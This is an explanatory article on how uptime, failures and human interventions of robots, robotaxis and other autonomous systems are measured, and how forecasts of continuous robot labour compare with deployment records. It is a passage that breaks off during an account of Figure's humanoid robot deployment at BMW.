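# Uptime and failure costs of deployed autonomous systems compared with projections

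## How are uptime, failure and human intervention measured?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include industrial robots, warehouse vehicles, driverless taxis ("robotaxis") and AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on computers. Forecasts and sales material often assume that such systems work around the clock with almost no human help. Companies, regulators and researchers record how often deployed systems stop, how long they stay stopped and how often someone has to step in. The terms used to compare these records with the projections come mostly from reliability engineering, the study of how and when products fail.

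*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the methods of reliability engineering to nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives. The field's measures suit equipment that either works or is broken, but fit less well when a machine works only because a person keeps intervening.

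A machine's uptime, its need for human help and its safety are different things that are easily confused. A driverless car that stops in the road at every unfamiliar object may never hurt anyone but still need human help every day, while a robot arm can run all year and then injure a worker. Reliability statistics can't establish whether a machine is safe, because they count failures without accounting for severity. NIST's handbook counts a catastrophic failure the same as a part drifting slightly out of specification, although it advises more testing where a wrong answer could endanger people.

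### Failures, repairs and availability

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next across a population of machines. *Reliability Metrics* (2015), a National Research Council chapter on testing US defence equipment, gives the customary estimate as the total operating time of all the machines on test divided by the number of failures. Ten robots that run 1,000 hours each and fail four times in total have an MTBF of 2,500 hours. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the machine works again.

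Availability, or uptime, is the share of scheduled time in which a system can do its job. IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, gives the most common formula:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 60,000 hours and repairs that last 8 hours has an availability of 60,000 / 60,008, or 99.99%, which leaves a little over an hour of downtime a year. A site running 1,000 of these robots nonstop accumulates 8.76 million robot-hours a year. Dividing by 60,000 gives about 146 failures, or one every two and a half days. The site therefore needs a technician and spare parts all year, even though each robot is almost always available.

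This sum assumes a constant failure rate, which describes only the middle of the "bathtub curve" that real products tend to follow. According to NIST's handbook, the rate starts high as early defects appear, drops over a few weeks or months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and climbs again when parts wear out.

An MTBF therefore does not measure how long a robot will last. A thousand robots that ran nonstop for one year and failed 146 times in total would have an MTBF of 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, even if they would all wear out in year five. IEEE's *Mean Time Between Failures (mtbf)* lists treating MTBF as service life among the common misuses of the measure.

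If the failure rate is constant, 63% of machines fail before they reach the MTBF. NIST's *Exponential* gives the chance that a machine runs for a time t without failing as e^(−t/MTBF), which is 37% when t equals the MTBF. For the robot with a 60,000-hour MTBF, the chance of at least one failure in the first year is about 14%.

### Which hours count

The formula leaves open what goes into "repair". Adams, in *Availability*, a NASA reference sheet, separates three versions:

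- Inherent availability counts only the time spent on unscheduled repairs.
- Achieved availability adds scheduled maintenance.
- Operational availability also adds waiting for parts and administrative delay.

Adams points out that inherent availability is the easiest figure to obtain and operational availability the hardest, since it depends on resources outside the design organisation. But operational availability is what a buyer experiences. If the robot with 8-hour repairs must wait two weeks for a part before each repair, its availability falls from 99.99% to 99.4%, and yearly downtime rises from about one hour to about fifty.

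Records from chip-making equipment show a similar gap. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, reported that machines that coat silicon wafers with metal were typically available 90% of the time. Scheduled maintenance took roughly 7%, which leaves about 3% for repairs. A manufacturer that counted only repairs as downtime could therefore have advertised about 97% availability.

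The chip industry has probably gone further than any other in defining these terms. SEMI, its equipment trade association, publishes a standard called E10 that sorts all of a machine's time into six states, such as productive, standby and unscheduled downtime. Even so, Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* gives four defensible availability figures for a single machine. They differ in whether engineers' experiments count as available time, and in whether the total includes hours when the factory had no plan to use the machine. The table applies her four definitions to an invented machine over four weeks (672 hours), with 48 hours with no planned use, 60 hours of experiments and 40 hours of downtime.

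| Hours counted as available | Divided by all 672 hours | Divided by the 624 scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|
| Production, standby and experiments | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| Production and standby only | 78.0% | 84.0% |

The 78.0% and 93.6% figures describe the same unchanged machine. Internal politics can also influence which hours a factory counts. Robinson reports that some factories mark a broken chamber as "non-scheduled" so that the maintenance team escapes blame, which removes the chamber's idle time from the scheduled hours.

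### Lines, fleets and shared faults

Most machines depend on other machines. Engineers call a system that needs every one of its parts a series system. Its reliability, the chance that every part survives a stated period, is the product of the parts' reliabilities. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, traces this rule to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. The rule also applies to availability if the parts fail and return to service independently of one another.

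If a production line has forty machines, each available 99.9% of the time, and stops whenever any one of them stops, the line is available 0.999^40, or 96.1%, of the time. Each machine is down for about 9 hours a year, and the line for about 340. For the line to reach 99.9%, each machine would have to be available 99.9975% of the time, or down for about 13 minutes a year. Factories reduce this effect by keeping half-finished parts between machines, so that a short stop at one machine does not halt the rest.

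Robots do not always fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event or defect that disables many machines at once, such as a bad software update, a network outage or a power cut. Averages do not distinguish it from scattered breakdowns. The fleet of 1,000 robots loses about 1,170 robot-hours a year to its 146 separate failures. One software fault that stopped all 1,000 robots for 70 minutes would cause the same loss and produce the same availability figure. When failures are scattered, a technician can visit one robot at a time while the others keep working, but a shared fault stops all work, and no reasonable repair crew is large enough if each robot needs a visit.

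A backup reduces downtime less when it can fail for the same reason as the main machine. Two independent machines that are each down 0.1% of the time are both down only one-millionth of the time. If a shared power supply causes all of that downtime, both are down 0.1% of the time, and the second machine doesn't reduce downtime at all. The standard models for series and backup systems in NIST's handbook assume that machines fail independently, so an analyst has to estimate shared faults separately.

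### Being available and being autonomous

An intervention is any human action a machine needs to continue its task correctly, from a remote answer to a physical rescue. Mean time between interventions is the average operating time between them.

A robot that runs for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help has an availability of 30/31, or 96.8%. So does a robot that runs for 30 days and then spends a day in the workshop. The second robot can be left unattended over a weekend, but the first needs help about 46 times a day, and its availability stays at 96.8% only if someone responds at once. If it waits five minutes each time before help arrives, its availability drops to 83%. How many such robots one person can look after depends on how often they need help at the same time.

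Barringer, in *What is availability?*, makes the general point that a system can have high availability and still fail often. Whether a machine can work alone is better judged by its chance of getting through a given period without help. If interventions arrive at random at a steady rate, the exponential formula applies again, with the mean time between interventions in place of the MTBF. A robot with a 30-minute mean has about one chance in nine million of finishing an 8-hour night shift without help. A 95% chance would require a mean of about 156 hours, roughly twenty times that of a robot that needs help once a shift, and a 99% chance would require nearly 800 hours.

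Robot developers have started to publish intervention rates. *Habilis-$\beta$* (2026), a paper by Tommoro Robotics about its own AI model for controlling robots, argues against the usual practice of testing one attempt at a time from a carefully prepared start. The company instead ran a humanoid robot on a repeating logistics task for an hour and recorded an intervention whenever the robot exceeded a time limit or an operator aborted the run. The robot completed 124 tasks an hour and needed help every 137 seconds on average. With π0.5, a competing model, it completed 19 tasks an hour and needed help every 46 seconds. Both models needed help so often that somebody had to stay beside the robot.

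### What counts as a failure

Each of these averages depends on which events analysts count. NIST's handbook leaves that decision to the reliability engineer and the customer. According to the National Research Council, analysts in defence testing generally count only mission-critical failures. A vehicle that needs constant minor attention can therefore still have a long MTBF.

The version of E10 that Weidman used made a distinction that suits robots well. An "assist" is an unplanned stop that ends when a person or a host computer restarts the machine, with no replacement of parts beyond specified consumables. A "failure" is any other unplanned stop. Together they make up the "interrupts", and the rates add:

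1/(mean time between interrupts) = 1/(mean time between assists) + 1/MTBF

If a machine runs for 720 hours in a month with 2 failures and 60 assists, its MTBF is 360 hours, but its mean time between interrupts, which counts both, is under 12 hours. A seller who quotes the first figure and a shift supervisor who deals with the interruptions will disagree about whether the machine is reliable. The abbreviation "MTBI" is also ambiguous, since it stands for "mean time between interrupts" in Weidman's talk and "mean time between interventions" in the Habilis-β paper.

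Whether a problem is counted can also depend on its cause. Weidman called anything that goes wrong a fault, and reserved "failure" for a problem with the equipment. A transport system jammed by particles normal to the process counts as a failure, while one jammed by a wrench someone left inside is only a fault. The distinction helps a manufacturer improve its design, but the machine stops either way, so an operator deciding how many staff it needs would want to count both.

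The number of interventions recorded depends partly on the supervisor. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied people with different levels of experience supervising an exploring robot. Novices tended to wait for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while one experienced participant intervened because the robot was navigating inefficiently. Another participant gave a robot that was stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. A patient supervisor will record fewer interventions than an impatient one with the same robot. Written rules such as Tommoro's time limits make the count more repeatable, though a longer limit would still make the result look better.

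### Per hour, per mile, per task

A rate also needs a denominator. *RELIABILITY TERMS*, a textbook glossary, gives examples ranging from machine failures per shift to ceramic cracks per 1,000 shocks, and the current SEMI standard includes mean cycles and mean work between failures as well as mean time. For autonomous systems, the usual denominators are hours, miles, trips and picks (items a robot grasps).

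The choice of unit can greatly change a comparison. Tommoro's robot ran for three times as many seconds between interventions as its competitor. In the same two test runs, it completed nearly five tasks per intervention, while the competitor needed about four interventions per completed task, a nineteenfold difference. Measuring by time makes slow machines look more reliable, because they attempt less each minute and so have fewer chances to go wrong.

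*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), a field report on a walking robot that surveys woodland, states that the robot operated autonomously for above 80% of the distance travelled, or 90% of the mission time. The share may be lower by distance because the operators drove the robot faster than it drove itself. Most interventions were short, under 20 seconds or 5 metres of manual driving, so neither percentage gives much idea of how often someone had to take the controls.

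Some invented figures show how the units convert. A warehouse arm that needs help once in 1,000 picks succeeds 99.9% of the time, but at 600 picks an hour it still needs a person every 100 minutes. If a robotaxi needs help once every 500 miles, carries passengers on 5-mile trips and drives 40% of its miles empty, it needs help once every 60 trips. Ignoring the empty miles would give a figure of once every 100 trips.

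Some researchers report the share of time under intervention instead of the time between interventions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the fraction of time steps in which an intervention, such as a stop or a request for help, is active. This rate is a workable measure of human workload, but like availability, it doesn't distinguish frequent short interventions from rare long ones. One minute in every 31 and one day in every 31 both give 3.2%. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) avoids this problem by suggesting several separate measures, calculated from maintenance logs: MTBF, MTTR, autonomous hours, the number of remote resets and weekly support tickets.

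Even with agreed definitions, measurements depend on the conditions in which they were made. The National Research Council says there is no "single true mean time between failures" for any system, because workload, surroundings, maintenance and the mix of machines all vary. A figure from a clean test hall may not apply in a dusty warehouse.

### From uptime to output

A machine can be available while producing very little. SEMI's scheme counts standby as uptime, so a delivery robot that sits fully charged in its dock all day can have 100% uptime. Productive hours are a narrower measure that counts only time the machine spends doing useful work, not time when it is merely switched on, charging, waiting or travelling empty.

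Factories account for the difference with overall equipment effectiveness (OEE), which multiplies availability by speed and by quality. Speed is actual output divided by what the machine would have made in the same running time at its rated pace, and quality is the share of output that is good. Pomorski, in *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification*, explains that the chip industry defines its version of OEE in E79, a companion standard to E10 that uses the time records E10 prescribes.

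Suppose a factory schedules a machine for 100 hours and rates it at 60 parts an hour, so a perfect run would yield 6,000 parts. The machine runs for 90 hours (90% availability) and makes 5,130 parts (95% of its rated pace), of which 98% are good. Its overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 83.8%, which is about 5,030 good parts. Because speed and quality normally can't exceed 100%, OEE is at most equal to availability, and in practice it is lower. A forecast that multiplies uptime by rated speed therefore overstates output even when its uptime figure is right.

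Many factories record short stops as lost speed instead of downtime. Under that method, the robot that needs a minute's help every half hour would be 100% available but running at 96.8% speed. The OEE is the same under either method, and it doesn't include the helper's wages.

### What a clean record proves

All these estimates are based on observed failures. A very dependable product fails so rarely that its maker struggles to gather enough failures to demonstrate how dependable it is, which NIST's handbook describes as a paradox. An estimate's precision improves only with the square root of the number of failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. Tommoro's one-hour run, with about 26 interventions, determines the average to within roughly 20% either way, if the interventions were independent.

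When no failures have been observed, statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, the upper 95% limit. After 300 trips without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The rule is common in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also considers how thorough the methods for detecting the event were, a question that applies equally to machines. Because 3/n is an upper limit and not a best estimate, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that quoting it as a side effect's frequency can make a rare event look more common than it is.

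The same reasoning works for running time. After T hours without a failure, the MTBF is at least about T/3 with 95% confidence, so 1,000 failure-free hours support a claim of about 330 hours. Analysts often quote a 50% estimate instead, which would give about 1,440 hours. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a software maker's manual, cautions that this estimate is only the failure rate at which a test has an even chance of finishing without a failure. Showing an MTBF of 60,000 hours at 95% confidence takes 180,000 failure-free hours. A thousand robots could supply those in eight days, but the test would be too short to show anything about wear.

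The rule also requires trials that are independent and that resemble the conditions of later use. Ten thousand trips without a failure in dry weather give no upper bound on the failure rate in snow. If a city-wide power cut would strand every car in a fleet, a month of 10,000 trips with the power on does not test for that failure.

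## What was projected about machines that run without stopping?

Most public projections about robots and driverless cars give a number of machines, a date or a cost per hour. They seldom include a mean time between failures, and most leave their assumptions about reliability unstated. For example, a forecaster who spreads a robot's price over 26,000 hours of work in three years allows no time for repairs. Claims that robots work without stopping are at least a decade old. Leavitt (2016), in *Warehouse Robots Boosting Productivity*, wrote that "they work 24/7 in the warehouse with nary a complaint".

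### Robotaxis

In April 2019 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, told investors that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. Owners would rent out their cars through Tesla's network, and Tesla estimated a gross profit of about $30,000 per car each year. Teslarati reported that Tesla assumed 90,000 miles a year, half of them without a passenger, and a gross profit of $0.65 a mile. These assumptions produce the $30,000 estimate if the $0.65 applies only to the 45,000 paid miles. The Drive reported that Tesla expected each car to last 11 years and a million miles, although its batteries at the time would last only 300,000 to 500,000 miles.

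Driving 90,000 miles a year means driving 247 miles every day. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that takes more than 12 hours a day, not counting charging, cleaning or repairs. *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quoted Musk on where some of the earnings figures came from: "We just randomly threw some numbers on there".

The 2020 deadline passed without a Tesla robotaxi service. The company started a small pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and a month later Musk predicted driverless rides for "probably half the population of the U.S. by the end of the year". Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025) reports that he called this a goal that depended on regulators. That autumn he forecast "500 or more" vehicles in the Austin area by the end of 2025.

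Tesla missed both targets. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reported that the whole fleet was 59 vehicles across three Texas cities in June 2026. Regulation may explain part of the first miss, but Tesla was already operating in Austin when Musk made the second forecast.

The 2025 forecasts also assumed that the cars would soon run without an employee on board. In July 2025 each car still carried a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and Fortune (2025) reported that a monitor had recently stopped one from driving over a railway crossing as a train approached. With one employee per car, a fleet can't grow faster than its staff. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reported that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by July 2026, only 380,000 of them without a monitor.

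Growth then picked up. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis drove 558,000 miles without a monitor in their best week, in October 2026. The service now exists, years later than forecast.

In January 2025, Musk estimated that an autonomous car would be in use for perhaps 50 to 55 of the 168 hours in a week, compared with about 10 for an ordinary car (Fortune, 2025). That leaves two thirds of the week for charging, repairs and periods without demand. The estimate fits poorly with his 2019 figures, since a car would have to average over 31 miles an hour to cover 90,000 miles a year in 55 hours a week.

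Two other companies set targets in 2021. General Motors told investors that Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary, could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, but stopped funding the service in December 2024. The Chinese technology company Baidu planned to offer robotaxis in 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030. It had reached 22 by October 2025.

Weekly paid rides with Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, rose tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every seven months. Waymo provided 50,000 a week in May 2024 and passed 100,000 later that year, according to Quartz. FutureSearch lists the later announcements of 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in February 2026 and 500,000 in late March 2026. In Waymo's (2026) announcement of a $16 billion funding round, an investor spoke of expanding to 20 more cities. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service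 to 3 major US cities* that the service was open in a total of 14 cities by September.

Waymo's public figure for weekly rides has barely changed since March, and in November the company still put it at "over half a million". However, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that September was Waymo's busiest month yet in California, with 1,528,823 rides. Nearly half of its miles carried no passenger, so Tesla's 2019 assumption about empty driving was about right.

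The growth in rides has not brought profit. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several other ventures, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

### Humanoid robots

In July 2025 Tesla set a target of making one million Optimus humanoid robots a year within five years, according to VectorShift. The deadline has not passed, but Optimus was a prototype in June 2026. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the world can make at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, because of the limited supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. That limit is about 30 times current output, which implies that the industry now makes about 17,000 a year. Tesla's target is twice the limit, although Epoch AI expects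 the limit to rise.

At least one bank forecast was too pessimistic. Goldman Sachs expected robot costs to fall by 15–20% a year but later estimated that they had fallen by 40% (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025, *The Industrial Explosion*).

The forecasts of hourly cost depend most directly on robots working continuously. In *Near-zero cost labor*, Seba, Dorr and Libby expected humanoid labour to cost $2 to $10 an hour from 2025. RethinkX, the think tank that published their forecast, has also given a much lower figure for a cheaper robot. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd made a similar estimate for mass-produced robots and thought that converted car factories might build a billion of them a year within five years.

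| Forecast | Hours a day | Working life | Lifetime hours | Cost per robot | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seba and colleagues | at least 20 | 3 years | about 20,000 | $40,000–$200,000 | $2–$10 |
| RethinkX | about 22 | about 5 years | about 40,000 | about $10,000 | about $0.25, before electricity and other running costs |
| Todd | 24 | 3 years | about 26,000 | $10,000 | $0.40, before maintenance, electricity and AI |

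Seba and colleagues assume a robot is productive for 7,000 hours a year. Running 20 hours a day would total 7,300 hours, so they allow 300 hours, or 4%, for all breakdowns, servicing and time without work. By counting all 7,000 hours as productive, they treat availability and useful output as the same thing.

Todd budgets a third of the purchase price each year for repairs. This roughly doubles the hardware cost, but he deducts no working hours for the time repairs take. Neither forecast includes wages for people who free, restart or supervise the robots.

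The number of people per robot affects the hourly cost more than the robot's working hours do. If Todd's robot worked only 8 hours a day and had the same repair bill, hardware and maintenance would come to about $2.30 an hour, still far below a US wage. If one worker on $30 an hour looked after ten such robots, that would add $3 an hour per robot. With one worker per robot, the robot's labour would cost more than the labour it replaced.

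Some forecasters expect a much slower build-up. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* allows 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or more robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that robots have many more precision joints than cars and that each robot would need a running-in period and whole-body calibration, and estimated that the move from laboratory to factory would take 20 years.

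### Robot labour in economic forecasts

Several researchers have asked what would happen to the economy if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Robots could then build more robots and the factories to make them, a feedback loop that Davidson and Hadshar call an "industrial explosion". These forecasts depend on AI that does not yet exist, so none has a deadline that has passed. Their assumptions about working hours can still be compared with the hours that real machines work.

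Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation, and describe their paper as a rough research note. One of their two methods asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. They start with a US manual worker's pay of about $40,000 a year, multiply it by three because robots "work day and night", and double it because AI would direct them as well as the best workers. A $100,000 robot would then earn $240,000 a year:

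100,000 / (40,000 × 3 × 2) = 0.42 years, or 5 months

The factor of three comes from running the robots 24 hours a day, with no downtime, instead of for one 8-hour shift. The example also assumes that they need no human help. The robots would take 7.5 months to pay for themselves if they worked 16 hours a day, and 15 months if they worked 8. One attendant for every ten robots on all three shifts would add about a week to the original 5 months, while one attendant per robot would double it to 10 months. Each robot would also have to last at least 3,650 working hours to repay its cost.

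Davidson and Hadshar call this scenario unrealistic. They lengthen the estimate to about a year, mainly because new factories are expensive and slow to build, and put more weight on their other method, which compares manufacturers' output with their capital. US manufacturers produce goods worth roughly half their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. This figure comes from real factories, so it already reflects output lost to breakdowns. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to a year or less, partly because they expect AI to run factories better and partly because automated factories could operate at night.

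Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, projects an even shorter payback time. A $30,000 robot "working around the clock" in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would repay its price in six weeks, after 1,000 hours of work without a pause. At 8 hours a day, it would take about four months.

Binder's main result depends less on this sum. He used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested its output. In his calculation, production doubled roughly every year, or in "well under two years" with construction delays included. Robots and computer chips make up such a small part of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the growth rate. Robots that wore out much sooner than expected would therefore affect this forecast less than they would affect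 the forecasts of hourly cost.

He also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This works if the remaining tasks can be combined into full-time jobs. Interventions are harder to combine, because a worker who has to stay near a robot in case it jams can't work elsewhere.

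*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, has robots working "almost 24/7", about five times the hours of an employee with a 40-hour week. It concludes that the robot population could double within months. An employee who takes holidays works about 1,800 hours a year, and five times that is 9,000, slightly more than the 8,760 hours in a year, so the multiplier leaves no room for downtime. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, counts the cost of computing but explicitly leaves out the cost of robots.

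Wear matters more in two other models. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, starts from the lifespans of existing machines: about 12,000 hours for long-haul trucks, 4,000 to 10,000 for tractors and 30,000 for computer-controlled milling machines. It supposes that a robot body might last 20,000 hours. If robots did 800 billion hours of work a year, factories would have to build 40 million a year just to replace the worn-out ones. A 20,000-hour lifespan would last ten years at 2,000 hours a year, but only 2.3 years if the robot ran nonstop.

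*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) turns this into a general condition. In its model the number of androids grows only if

(r / δ) × e^(Ka) > 1

Here r is the basic rate at which each android adds new ones, δ is the rate at which androids retire, a is the number of androids, and K describes how production per android changes as that number grows. If K is zero and androids last three years on average, their number grows only if each adds more than one new android in that time. If they last only one year, they must build three times as fast. A forecast that leaves out retirement assumes that androids are already being added faster than they retire.

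### What counts in the forecasters' favour

A full-time employee works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a robot available only half the time would offer 84. A forecast of cheap robot labour can therefore hold even if availability is far below the 96% or more that the cost forecasts assume.

But the extra hours are mostly nights and weekends, and they are cheap only if nobody has to be there. If a robot often needs help, its owner has to pay for a night shift or accept that it may stand idle until morning.

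In a separate report on robot capabilities, Epoch AI says robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people and argues that working 20 hours a day makes up for this. Twenty hours a day, seven days a week, is 3.5 times a 40-hour week. A robot three times slower than a person would slightly outproduce one employee, but a robot ten times slower would do about a third of the employee's work.

Forecasters can also expect early machines to be the least reliable, because failures from early defects become less common and manufacturers correct faults in later models. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how costs fall with experience in other industries and concluded that robot production would probably have to double one to five times for costs to halve. They say they have no trustworthy data for robots. Their estimates also concern the cost of making machines, and a cheaper robot may not need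 help less often.

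## How often do factory robots stop, and why?

An industrial arm stands in one place, usually behind a fence, and repeats a programmed movement. Factories have used such arms for decades, so these arms are the best test of how long a robot can run without help. The arm seldom breaks, but it also has to stop when the equipment around it jams, leaks or misplaces parts, which happens much more often.

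### The arm and the cell around it

Robot makers quote a mean time between failures (MTBF) of tens of thousands of hours for their arms. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) lists claims of 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 hours. *FMECA and FTA analysis for industrial and collaborative robots* (Scriboni, 2020), a master's thesis from Turin, gives 60,000 hours for Fanuc and 80,000 for ABB, two of the largest makers. Both figures assume continuous operation.

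Sickler also quotes a claim that "a new robot will run up to 43 years before it fails". An MTBF of 100,000 hours equals 43 years only if the robot works about 45 hours a week. A robot running nonstop would reach that total in just over 11 years. Neither figure is a lifespan, and Scriboni puts the usual life of a robot system at 10 to 15 years.

Some reliability figures are calculated rather than observed. Hausladen estimated the reliability of a controller's drive system from models of its components in *An improved reliability assessment of a modular robot controller*. ABB, by contrast, has collected field data from its installed robots since 2002, as described in *Data-based robot maintenance*. The data cover only movement, such as the torque at each joint, so they can reveal a worn gear but not a blocked parts feeder elsewhere in the cell.

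A robot cell is a complete workstation made up of the arm, its controller, the gripper or welding gun at the end of the arm, sensors, and the machines that bring and remove parts. NIST describes the arm alone as relatively robust, but the whole system as more complicated and harder to predict as it ages.

Even the arm needs more attention than its MTBF implies. Fanuc sells a service that orders a replacement part and sends a technician before the old part fails, which avoids a failure but still requires work. Arms can also deteriorate without stopping. Scriboni explains that a controller can compensate for friction in a worn joint by sending more current to the motor. An arm that loses a little accuracy may make bad welds while remaining fully available.

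### The 12% figure

Companies that sell automation often repeat that robot cells are out of action 12% of the time. Sickler, who was president of the robot-monitoring company Tend.ai, credited the *International Journal of Performability Engineering* with finding an average "reliability" of 88% and a mean time to failure of 87 minutes. The automation company Formic cites the same journal, and its *When automation fails is the robot to blame* gives the figure as "approximately 12% of the year on average".

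Neither company names the paper, its authors or the number of cells studied. The 12% may come from a case study of one industrial robot system that the journal published in 2015, but neither article confirms this. If it does come from that study, it describes a single installation. Because its source is uncertain, the figure should not be used as an industry average.

Sickler's breakdown of the causes has a similar problem, because he says the data came from more than 400 factories but doesn't say who collected it. Formic restated this as "a survey of 400 factory owners". Multiplying out Sickler's percentages gives the following shares.

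| Cause of stop | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Equipment other than the robot, such as conveyors, sensors and paint guns | 80% |
| Robot out of position, for example after a collision | 9% |
| Robot program, sensor and other faults | 6% |
| Broken robot part, such as a gear or bearing | 5% |

According to Sickler, staff fixed three quarters of the problems outside the robot within 12 minutes. A much smaller number of failures took from one to almost three hours to fix.

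These figures don't fit the makers' claims, even for the arm alone. If a cell stops every 87 minutes and 5% of stops involve a broken robot part, the robot breaks about once every 29 hours of running. Sickler also treats the percentages as shares of lost time, so broken parts would account for 5% of the 12% of hours lost, or 0.6% of all hours. If each repair takes three hours, the robot would still break down about every 500 hours, while makers claim 40,000 hours or more. The two sets of figures probably describe different robots or use different definitions of failure.

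### Records from car plants

The ranking of causes is easier to believe than the rates, because a detailed field study found a similar pattern. *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines* (Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues, 2025) examined a spot-welding cell at a South African car-parts supplier. The cell ran two 12-hour shifts a day, and maintenance records listed 460 faults from 2020 to 2022.

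| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Water | 95 |
| Tip dressing (reshaping the worn welding electrodes) | 80 |
| Clamp | 60 |
| Light curtain (safety beams that stop the cell when something crosses them) | 60 |
| Robot stuck | 50 |
| Part sensor | 35 |
| Weak weld | 30 |
| Part stuck | 20 |
| Incomplete weld spot | 15 |
| Weld spot out of position | 15 |

The cell had about three faults a week. "Robot stuck" made up 11% of them, or one every three weeks. Even if the cell had run nonstop for all three years, about 26,000 hours, the robot would have got stuck about every 525 hours. That doesn't contradict an MTBF of 60,000 hours, because a stuck arm is not necessarily broken, though somebody has to free it.

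Many of the other faults came from ordinary wear and dirt. Molten metal that splashed onto the locating pins, for example, could leave a finished part stuck in its fixture. Some faults came from untrained operators, who could load the wrong part or load a part the wrong way round.

The study's counts of stops and ranking of causes are more reliable than its figures for how long the stops lasted. Alaka and colleagues attribute 3,647 minutes of downtime to maintenance, an average of 8 minutes per fault, and 4,603 minutes to all causes. That total is 77 hours in three years, well under 1% of the time. But they also report that the cell was available only 70–72% of the time, far below the 97% the supplier needed. If the cell was scheduled around the clock for 250 days a year, that availability would mean about 5,000 hours of downtime over the three years. The reported minutes may be averages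 presented as totals, since the study's method averages downtime by day and by month.

The cell's MTBF showed no trend in 2020, rose during 2021 and fell during 2022, which Alaka and colleagues attribute to unstable maintenance. A single MTBF for all three years would not show these changes.

Larger plants can do much better. Scriboni summarises an older study by A. G. Starr and colleagues of a typical car-body plant with 200 to 300 robots. A production line there might have 20 robots in series, so one failure can stop them all. Early evidence suggested that the lines were available more than 98% of the time, which requires each robot station to be available about 99.9% of the time.

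The arms probably cause only a small share of the remaining 2%. If each arm has an MTBF of 60,000 hours, a line of 20 has an arm failure every 3,000 hours, or about every four months of nonstop running. If each repair takes 8 hours, arm failures alone would reduce the line's availability to 99.7%. A line with 98% availability loses more than seven times as much time, so either repairs take much longer or most of the stops have other causes.

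Car plants used to keep a spare robot, or a station where people could take over the work by hand, in case a robot failed. Starr and colleagues found that designers were abandoning both. Spare robots sat idle most of the time, and each station needed its own tools and fixtures. People were slower than the robots, and automated plants had few workers to spare. Without a backup, a line's availability depends heavily on how fast a technician can repair it.

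The gap between 98% and about 70% exists partly because the first figure covers lines in large car plants and the second covers a single cell with poor maintenance. Detailed records would help explain such gaps. *Failure rate distributions for flexible manufacturing systems*, an empirical study of automated production, argues that without documented failures and repairs, researchers build their models on false assumptions about how these systems behave.

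### Humanoid robots in commercial use

Humanoid robots have much shorter records, and nearly all the figures come from the companies that make them. The most detailed account, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* by the American robot maker Figure, describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three at a time on a fixture, where industrial arms welded them.

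Figure reports that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The robots worked 10-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months at a single station.

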